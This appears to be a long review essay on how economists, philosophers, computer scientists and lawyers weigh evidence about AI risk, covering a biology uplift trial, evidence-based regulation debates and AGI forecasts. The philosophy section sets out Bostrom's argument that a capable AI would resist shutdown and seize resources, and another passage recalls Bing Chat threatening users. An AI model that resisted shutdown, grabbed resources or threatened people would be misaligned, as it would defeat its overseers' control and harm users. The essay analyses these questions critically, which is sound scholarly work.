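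With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones starts it at about 6. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10, and the society accepts a 33% cumulative chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), the society should stop after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. This difference comes entirely from an assumption about how much people value becoming richer, so better benchmarks or incident reports would not settle it.

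Models can also overturn the obvious conclusion about a risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy faces a greater yearly risk of catastrophe. But faster growth can sometimes reduce the total risk in this model, because society becomes rich enough to prioritise safety sooner.

Economists sometimes look to financial markets for evidence of future economic growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which should push up interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research that found higher long-term real interest rates where people expected more growth. So if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, rates should be rising. But rates are evidence of what investors believe, and investors may be wrong about AI.

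### Philosophy

Philosophers often work on questions for which no data exist. They first ask whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and then whether each premise is plausible, which they test with counterexamples and imagined cases. They distrust arguments in which a word such as "intelligence" or "goal" changes its meaning partway through, and they don't conclude that something is impossible just because it has never happened.

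One influential argument for catastrophic risk comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In simplified form, it runs:

1. A machine far more capable than people could have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, certain means would usually help, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources.
3. A highly capable machine would pursue the means that help it.
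4. So unless people had chosen its goals very carefully, such a machine would probably resist being switched off and take resources that people need.

The second premise is known as instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined it by using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. In a single choice between staying on and being switched off, every set of desires that favours staying on has a mirror image that favours being switched off. Rationality alone therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to protect itself in that choice.

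Gallow found that an agent that has to plan several choices would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open for later. But he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that rationality supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that developers don't pick a machine's desires at random. They train systems to finish long, difficult tasks, and a system usually can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. The dispute is then about what training produces, which computer scientists can test. Gallow's critique shows which premise needs more support, though it doesn't show that advanced AI is safe.

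### Four ways to read a trial with laboratory novices

All four disciplines have reason to care about *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be relevant to making a virus. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

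The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. This surprised most of the 77 forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

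| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate decrease, no effect and more than a doubling. The AI group also did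 better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

A computer scientist could read the trial as a warning about benchmarks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology problems. Neither result carried over to finishing the core sequence in a physical laboratory, so the computer-based tests seem to have predicted that outcome poorly.

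Another computer scientist could say that the trial underestimates what AI can do. It measured the models together with the participants' skill at using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help. The models are also out of date, since four new frontier models appeared during the trial and more have followed. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

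Some researchers would give little weight to statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. On that view, the intermediate steps and the records of how participants used the models may be more informative than the 5.2% and 6.6% figures.

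A lawyer would see no claim for damages in the trial, because nobody was injured. But suppose that someone later used AI in an attack and the victims sued the developer. In cases about toxic substances, some American courts have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk, which would mean that at least half of the illnesses among exposed people would not have happened without it. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of these illnesses due to it is (R − 1)/R. The trial's estimate of 1.42 gives 30%, which is too low to show that the attack probably would not have happened without AI. The top of the interval, 2.62, gives 62%, which would be enough. The comparison is loose because the trial measured success at tasks, not attacks, but on this evidence the developer would have the better case on causation.

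The same lawyer could use the trial to argue foreseeability against the developer. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, the estimated probability that AI helps on a typical task is 85.5%. A developer that knew of this estimate would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen its model helping a novice.

An economist would value the randomisation because it makes the two groups comparable, but would care more about the cost of being wrong than about whether the result was statistically significant. Before learning the result, Parry and colleagues' median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, with "major" meaning at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. At $1 trillion, the expected loss is $3 billion. If AI raised the probability by a tenth, the expected loss would rise by $300 million, over 150 times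 the $1.9 million that METR gives as the cost of the trial. An effect too small for the trial to detect could therefore still be worth paying to prevent. A different economist might reply that the trial can't provide the estimate of AI's effect that this calculation needs, because paid volunteers, most of them undergraduates, behave differently from someone planning an attack.

A philosopher would ask which premise the result bears on. It counts against the claim that AI in mid-2025 made novices much more likely to complete this kind of work. It is little evidence about whether later models will help experts do something worse, so someone who argues from the premise that they will can accept the result and keep their conclusion.

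How strongly the trial counts against the first claim depends on how likely a null result would have been if the claim were true. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. If AI had no effect, the trial would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% threshold. If AI doubled the odds, it would have found no significant effect 64% of the time. Hearing only that the result was not significant should therefore raise confidence in "no effect" from 50% to about 60%. The trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. If the alternative were that AI tripled the odds, confidence in "no effect" should rise to about 78%.

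All of these readings are compatible with the statement that AI models from mid-2025 probably did not make novices much better at completing this work, but may have helped a little. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, comes close to this when it reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". A panel with members from all four disciplines could probably agree on that statement, but would have more trouble agreeing on what safeguards it justifies.

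Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after the trial, which provides some evidence of how much a shared result can reduce disagreement. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The spread of estimates narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing.

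### Why AI safety has few studies of people

Trials like this one are rare. To find out why, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with people and society, 25 worked on governance (including law and economics) and 10 on philosophy and ethical theory.

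Researchers in every group thought studies with human participants would be more useful to their work than their current practice reflects. One governance researcher said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Asked what had held them back, the researchers rated lack of time highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust scored 1.2. After losing a grant, one interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

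Researchers expressed more resistance in the interviews than is apparent from these averages. Some junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged work with human participants, and one feared colleagues would take her less seriously as a theorist if she did such work. Some technical researchers suspected that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, was easier to manipulate than numbers. Others had objections that researchers in any discipline would recognise. They thought many existing trials were badly designed, or that developers update models too often for studies of people to keep up.

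Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue research involving people. They base this partly on ratings of how useful different methods would be for four risks, from the erosion of programming skills to human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, researchers who study AI and society rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also favoured methods involving people, but by about 0.4 points, a preference 0.32 points smaller. For extinction, the model implies that technical researchers saw almost no difference between the two kinds of method.

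This may not be a mistake. For the extinction scenario, the methods without human participants included examining a model's internal workings and testing for misaligned values, which may well be as useful as interviewing the teams that deploy AI. The ratings show that the groups have different preferences, but not which group is right. The finding that technical researchers collaborate less with other disciplines is easier to interpret, and more worrying for anyone who wants a joint position.

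The sample has clear limits. More than 90% of participants worked in North America or Europe, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where developers run many of their own evaluations. The researchers who wrote the paper have all studied human participants, and they acknowledge that interview volunteers were probably already sympathetic to such work, so the strongest sceptics may be largely missing.

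## Must evidence of harm come before regulation?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while good evidence is scarce and experts disagree about what it shows. Some researchers want strong evidence of a risk before governments pass laws that are costly or hard to reverse. Others reply that the lack of good evidence is itself a reason to pass laws that would produce more.

### The case for a high standard

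*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, argued for caution in September 2024. It appeared during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor later vetoed. Most of the seventeen authors are computer scientists, including Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song, but the group also has a legal scholar, Daniel Ho, and a sociologist, Alondra Nelson. They described two extreme positions, strong regulation to prevent extreme risks and no regulation for fear of inhibiting innovation, and proposed evidence-based policy as an alternative to both.

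Their central claim is that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Otherwise, they argue, a major law may do more harm than good. They define neither phrase. A ban on releasing certain models would presumably be highly committal and a duty to fill in a form would not, but a licensing scheme could be classed either way. A lawyer might take "a high evidentiary standard" to mean proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while a computer scientist might take it to mean a result that other laboratories have repeated.

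Bommasani and colleagues want more research on risks, more transparency from developers, early warning systems, better defences and less fragmentation among AI researchers, rather than simply waiting. They suggest that transparency requirements and a registry of capable models could help, but say several questions need further study, including which models the rules should cover. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order then in force both set thresholds by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues say no solid evidence supports the numbers chosen.

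They also propose a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses in advance. For example, researchers might agree now on what should happen if a trial showed that AI makes novices much better at virus-related laboratory work. Someone who thinks this will never happen gives up little by agreeing. But anyone who dislikes the response has a reason to demand a condition so strict that no trial could meet it.

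### Risk compared with what?

Bommasani and colleagues want studies to measure AI's marginal risk against existing technologies such as internet search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had worked out how to assess it for open-weight models. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
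2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. In the first, the automated search for security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same AI models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. In the second, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, so the comparison does not always favour developers. People had long used Photoshop for this, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and users could adapt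 them to depict a specific person. There were already victims, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, so nobody could realistically withdraw them.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They conclude that those studies do not, on their own, show that open models increase the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. The missing steps help explain why researchers disagreed. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen looks less alarming if the same information is on Wikipedia.

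Such judgements can go out of date quickly. The low rating for finding security flaws dates from February 2024, and Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks has grown since the previous edition. Yet most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over, which many safety researchers worry about most.

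A more basic problem arises if each new model is compared only with the previous one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10% over the previous model, no single release would look alarming, but by the tenth the risk would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

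Developers use moving baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines and often compare their models with competitors'. Microsoft's safety framework, for instance, considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies are willing to take.

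*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, attacks the idea more bluntly, as a version of the excuse that everyone else is doing it. A commenter who disagreed with the post's arithmetic offered a different example. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The probability of catastrophe is

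0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 89.3%.

Together, the three developers create a risk of 89.3%. With only two, the risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%, so each of the three can truthfully say that its own work adds only 2.9 percentage points. These numbers are extreme, but the pattern appears whenever several developers could each cause the same disaster. Marginal risk measured against competitors is what a government would gain by stopping one developer, and it is almost no help in predicting what a rule for all of them would achieve. Bommasani and colleagues recommend comparing with technologies such as search engines instead, which largely avoids this problem.

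### Who produces the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the truth, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect certain risks.

Companies choose what to reveal about harms from their systems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Other harms are hard to measure even with full access. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, and a simple test will miss this.

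Unprecedented harms are even easier to overlook. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a one-in-four chance of failing, nine in a row would succeed about 8% of the time (0.75⁹).

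The remaining biases concern the researchers themselves, who come from a narrow range of backgrounds and so may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India. Many also depend on the industry they study. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding or awards from them. They also note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. This complicates the proposal in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), because the companies facing regulation are major contributors to the conference.

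Casper and colleagues then point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. To show how little the language has changed, they print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart. The first is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, the second from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and the third from Fred Singer's 1990 argument against action on climate change.

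The resemblance proves less than it seems to. By 1965, researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had already fallen ill, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were right. People have presumably also asked for more evidence in response to warnings that turned out to be wrong, and a fair test would count those cases too. Still, the history shows that companies facing regulation have a motive to ask for more evidence. Rishi Bommasani, the 2024 text's lead author, later accepted part of this point, saying in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the desire for evidence had in the past "been used to stymie governance".

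The most personal criticism concerns conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 text's seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, although the text listed only their academic affiliations. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl).

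In October 2024, the authors added a disclaimer saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the text reflected their personal views. Casper and colleagues considered this inadequate because it still did not disclose the conflicts. A 2025 successor in *Science* names companies, including World Labs, Databricks, Anyscale and Together AI, though the criticism may not have prompted this.

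Readers should have known about these ties from the start, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The 2024 text also raises the possibility of transparency requirements and a model registry, which companies might well prefer to avoid, so it does not read like a simple attempt at delay. The dispute also seems to have been less hostile than the accusation suggests. Casper and colleagues thank both Bommasani and Song for discussions, and Casper and Bommasani both later served in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

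### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not necessarily a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation.

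Bommasani and colleagues criticise the lack of solid evidence behind computing thresholds, but this lack matters much more for a ban than for a registry. If a government banned models above a certain threshold, a badly chosen number could block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. If the threshold only determined which developers had to register their models, a mistake would mainly create unnecessary paperwork, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI.

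Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence:

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | (1) A government institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems |
| Documentation by developers | (2) Registration of frontier models; (3) intended uses and basic facts about each model; (4) internal risk assessments; (5) independent risk assessments; (6) plans to reduce risks to society; (7) monitoring after release; (8) security measures; (9) computing resources; (10) shutdown procedures |
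| Accountability | (11) Access to these documents, in full for the authorities and redacted for the public; (12) power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | (13) Labels on AI-generated content; (14) protection for whistleblowers; (15) incident reporting |

By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals and partly met five as of February 2025. Britain and Canada had met only the first, and none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had met the twelfth.

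Most of the list concerns documentation because companies currently have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later help an opposing lawyer. If every developer had to document its risks and a court could compare the results, a developer that had looked less carefully than its competitors would be at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

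They answer the complaint that 15 requirements are too many by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most burdensome ones. This answer is weaker for a small developer that has made no such promises and has no compliance department. They also respond to the worry that reports will lead to stricter laws, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

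A harder objection is that process rules can turn into substantive ones. If the law requires an independent assessment before release and there are few qualified assessors, the assessment will delay the release. If a regulator can refuse to register a model, registration is in effect a licence. Casper and colleagues avoid much of this problem because their goals mostly require developers to document and report, not to obtain permission. But a legislature that adopted these goals could easily add the power to refuse registration.

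The 2025 successor in *Science*, by Bommasani and 19 colleagues, is much closer to Casper and colleagues' position than the 2024 text was. It drops the sentence about a high standard for highly committal policy. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the key idea is for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Companies could be more open about how they reduce risks, and governments could encourage them to let outsiders test models before release. The published results would include the test conditions, such as how much time and access the testers had. Legal "safe harbours" could protect researchers who test models in good faith.

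Most of these proposals closely resemble one of the 15 goals, but the two groups differ in emphasis. Bommasani speaks of incentives for outside testing, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it. Neither group says how much evidence would justify a ban.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public comments showed confusion about evidence-based and evidence-generating policy. The terms sound alike but can lead to opposite advice. If evidence is missing, evidence-based policy may be a reason to wait, while evidence-generating policy is a reason to pass a reporting law.

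### The evidence dilemma

International reports now call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench ineffective or even harmful policies, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN's scientific panel on AI also uses the term "evidence dilemma", according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*.

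Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that only developers have. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during training and how their models performed on internal tests. Outsiders often can't check this by building a comparable model, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Capabilities also improve from month to month, while major laws typically take years to pass.

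Waiting another year for more research may improve the tests, but it will not reveal what a company keeps to itself. Governments need disclosure rules or companies willing to share to learn that. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be. If the tests are poor, a developer can also comply fully and still report that a dangerous model is safe.

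*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that the dilemma cannot justify broad restrictions based on speculative claims alone. It recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise the rules as they learn more. This is sensible as long as the rules do get revised. A legislature that took three years to pass a law may not want to reopen it, so the warning about entrenchment should be taken seriously.

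### When is it worth waiting?

A calculation shows what a government trades off when it waits. The numbers are invented, and the example does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose an AI danger has probability *p* of being real. If it is real, it will cause harm costing 100. A rule costs *c* and cuts the harm by 40%. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a 30% chance that the harm happens before the year is up.

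If the government acts now, it pays *c* whatever happens. If the danger is real, a harm of 60 remains, so the expected cost is

c + 60p.

If it waits and the danger is not real, it pays nothing. If the danger is real, there is a 30% chance of suffering the full harm of 100 and a 70% chance of passing the rule in time, at a cost of *c* plus the remaining 60. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

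p × [0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (c + 60)] = p × (72 + 0.7c).

Acting now is better when c + 60p is less than p × (72 + 0.7c), which means when

p > c / (12 + 0.7c).

The 12 is the benefit of acting early, a 30% chance of preventing a harm of 40. The 0.7*c* reflects that, if the danger is real, the government would probably have paid for the rule later anyway.

| Rule | Cost (*c*) | Act now if *p* is above | Threshold if the government must act now or never (c/40) |
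|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Mandatory outside testing | 1 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Restriction on release | 5 | 32% | 12.5% |

The last column gives some support to the case for waiting. The threshold is roughly three times as high when the government can learn first, because the government may discover that it never needed the rule.

The table also shows that people who disagree about expensive rules can agree on cheap ones. If three researchers put the probability of real danger at 2%, 10% and 40%, all three should support the reporting duty. Only the researchers at 10% and 40% should support mandatory testing, and only the one at 40% should support restricting releases. The three can issue a joint statement in favour of reporting without first agreeing on how likely the danger is.

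But this assumes that a reporting duty prevents as much harm as a restriction, which is unlikely. If the duty cut the harm by only 5%, the 12 in the formula would fall to 1.5 and the threshold would rise from 1.6% to about 12%. Two of the three researchers would then prefer to wait.

The better argument for reporting is that it provides information, which the calculation so far has treated as free. Suppose instead that the government learns the truth after a year only if it has introduced a reporting duty, which costs 0.2 and prevents no harm by itself. Without one, it has to choose between restricting releases now, at a cost of 5, and never restricting them. It then has three options:

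- Do nothing, with an expected cost of 100p.
- Restrict releases now, with an expected cost of 5 + 60p.
- Require reports first and restrict releases later if the danger is real, with an expected cost of 0.2 + 75.5p.

Requiring reports first is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 0.8%, and better than restricting releases now if *p* is below about 31%. The researchers who put *p* at 2% and 10% would both choose it. The one who puts it at 40% would rather restrict releases now, but would still prefer reports to nothing. All three can therefore support a reporting duty, even if it prevents no harm directly. This is essentially Casper and colleagues' case for process regulation, and it holds only if the reports would reveal the danger.

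The result also depends heavily on timing. For the testing rule that costs 1, the threshold is 7.9% if there is a 30% chance that the harm comes before the evidence, 34% if that chance is 5%, and about 4% if it is 60%. Two researchers who both think the danger is 20% likely could therefore disagree about whether to require testing now because one expects the harm much sooner.

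## Why do forecasts differ so much, and what does that do to joint advocacy?

The case for acting early against an AI danger depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it could arrive. Researchers disagree widely about both. Recent forecasts of when AI could take over most human work range from the late 2020s to the 2090s, and experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from zero to almost 100%. Anyone drafting a joint statement has to decide how urgent it should sound, and signatories with such different forecasts will disagree about that.

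### When do forecasters expect advanced AI?

Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

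The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. People can easily leave out this condition when they quote the date. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability would reach 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

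AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The responses date from December 2024, well over a year before publication. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

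The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

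Forecasts on the platform Metaculus fall in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In late July, Metaculus's question list showed forecast dates of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median date |
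|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
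| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### How much do definitions explain?

Definitions and wording matter a great deal. AI Impacts' respondents gave dates 56 years apart for machines doing every task better than people and machines doing every occupation better. A machine that could do the first could presumably do the second, since occupations consist of tasks. The 2023 round had a similar gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference but thinks definitions and wording contribute. People may imagine something different when they read "occupation", such as a surgeon or a priest.

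The Metaculus dates differ for a more ordinary reason. The question about the first general AI system includes a robotics test, in which the system has to assemble a model car, while the "weakly general" question has no such test. It makes sense that the easier milestone is forecast four years sooner.

But definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagree so much. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The institute's experts give AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100. If anything, the AI Futures Project's milestone is harder to reach, because "top human experts" is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

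Some smaller differences push the institute's dates later. A company may use a system internally before selling it, the panel may take time to agree that AGI exists, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. These could plausibly add a few years, but hardly more than a decade, so the rest of the gap comes from the two groups expecting different things to happen.

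They also had different evidence. The institute's survey closed six months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

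They changed their minds quickly, which is reasonable if the METR estimate is right. But it is a single estimate from one company, with a wide range, and Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Others read the same evidence more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) forecasts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years.

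### The many meanings of 10%

Estimates of "p(doom)" are even harder to compare than dates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates from several colleagues and former colleagues in the industry. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams expects governments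 to act, he may be no more worried than Irving.

The figure of 10% turns up especially often, with a different meaning almost every time:

- In AI Impacts' survey, it is the median estimate that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. It was 5% a year earlier.
- Geoffrey Hinton, in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He also says that nobody knows how to estimate it.
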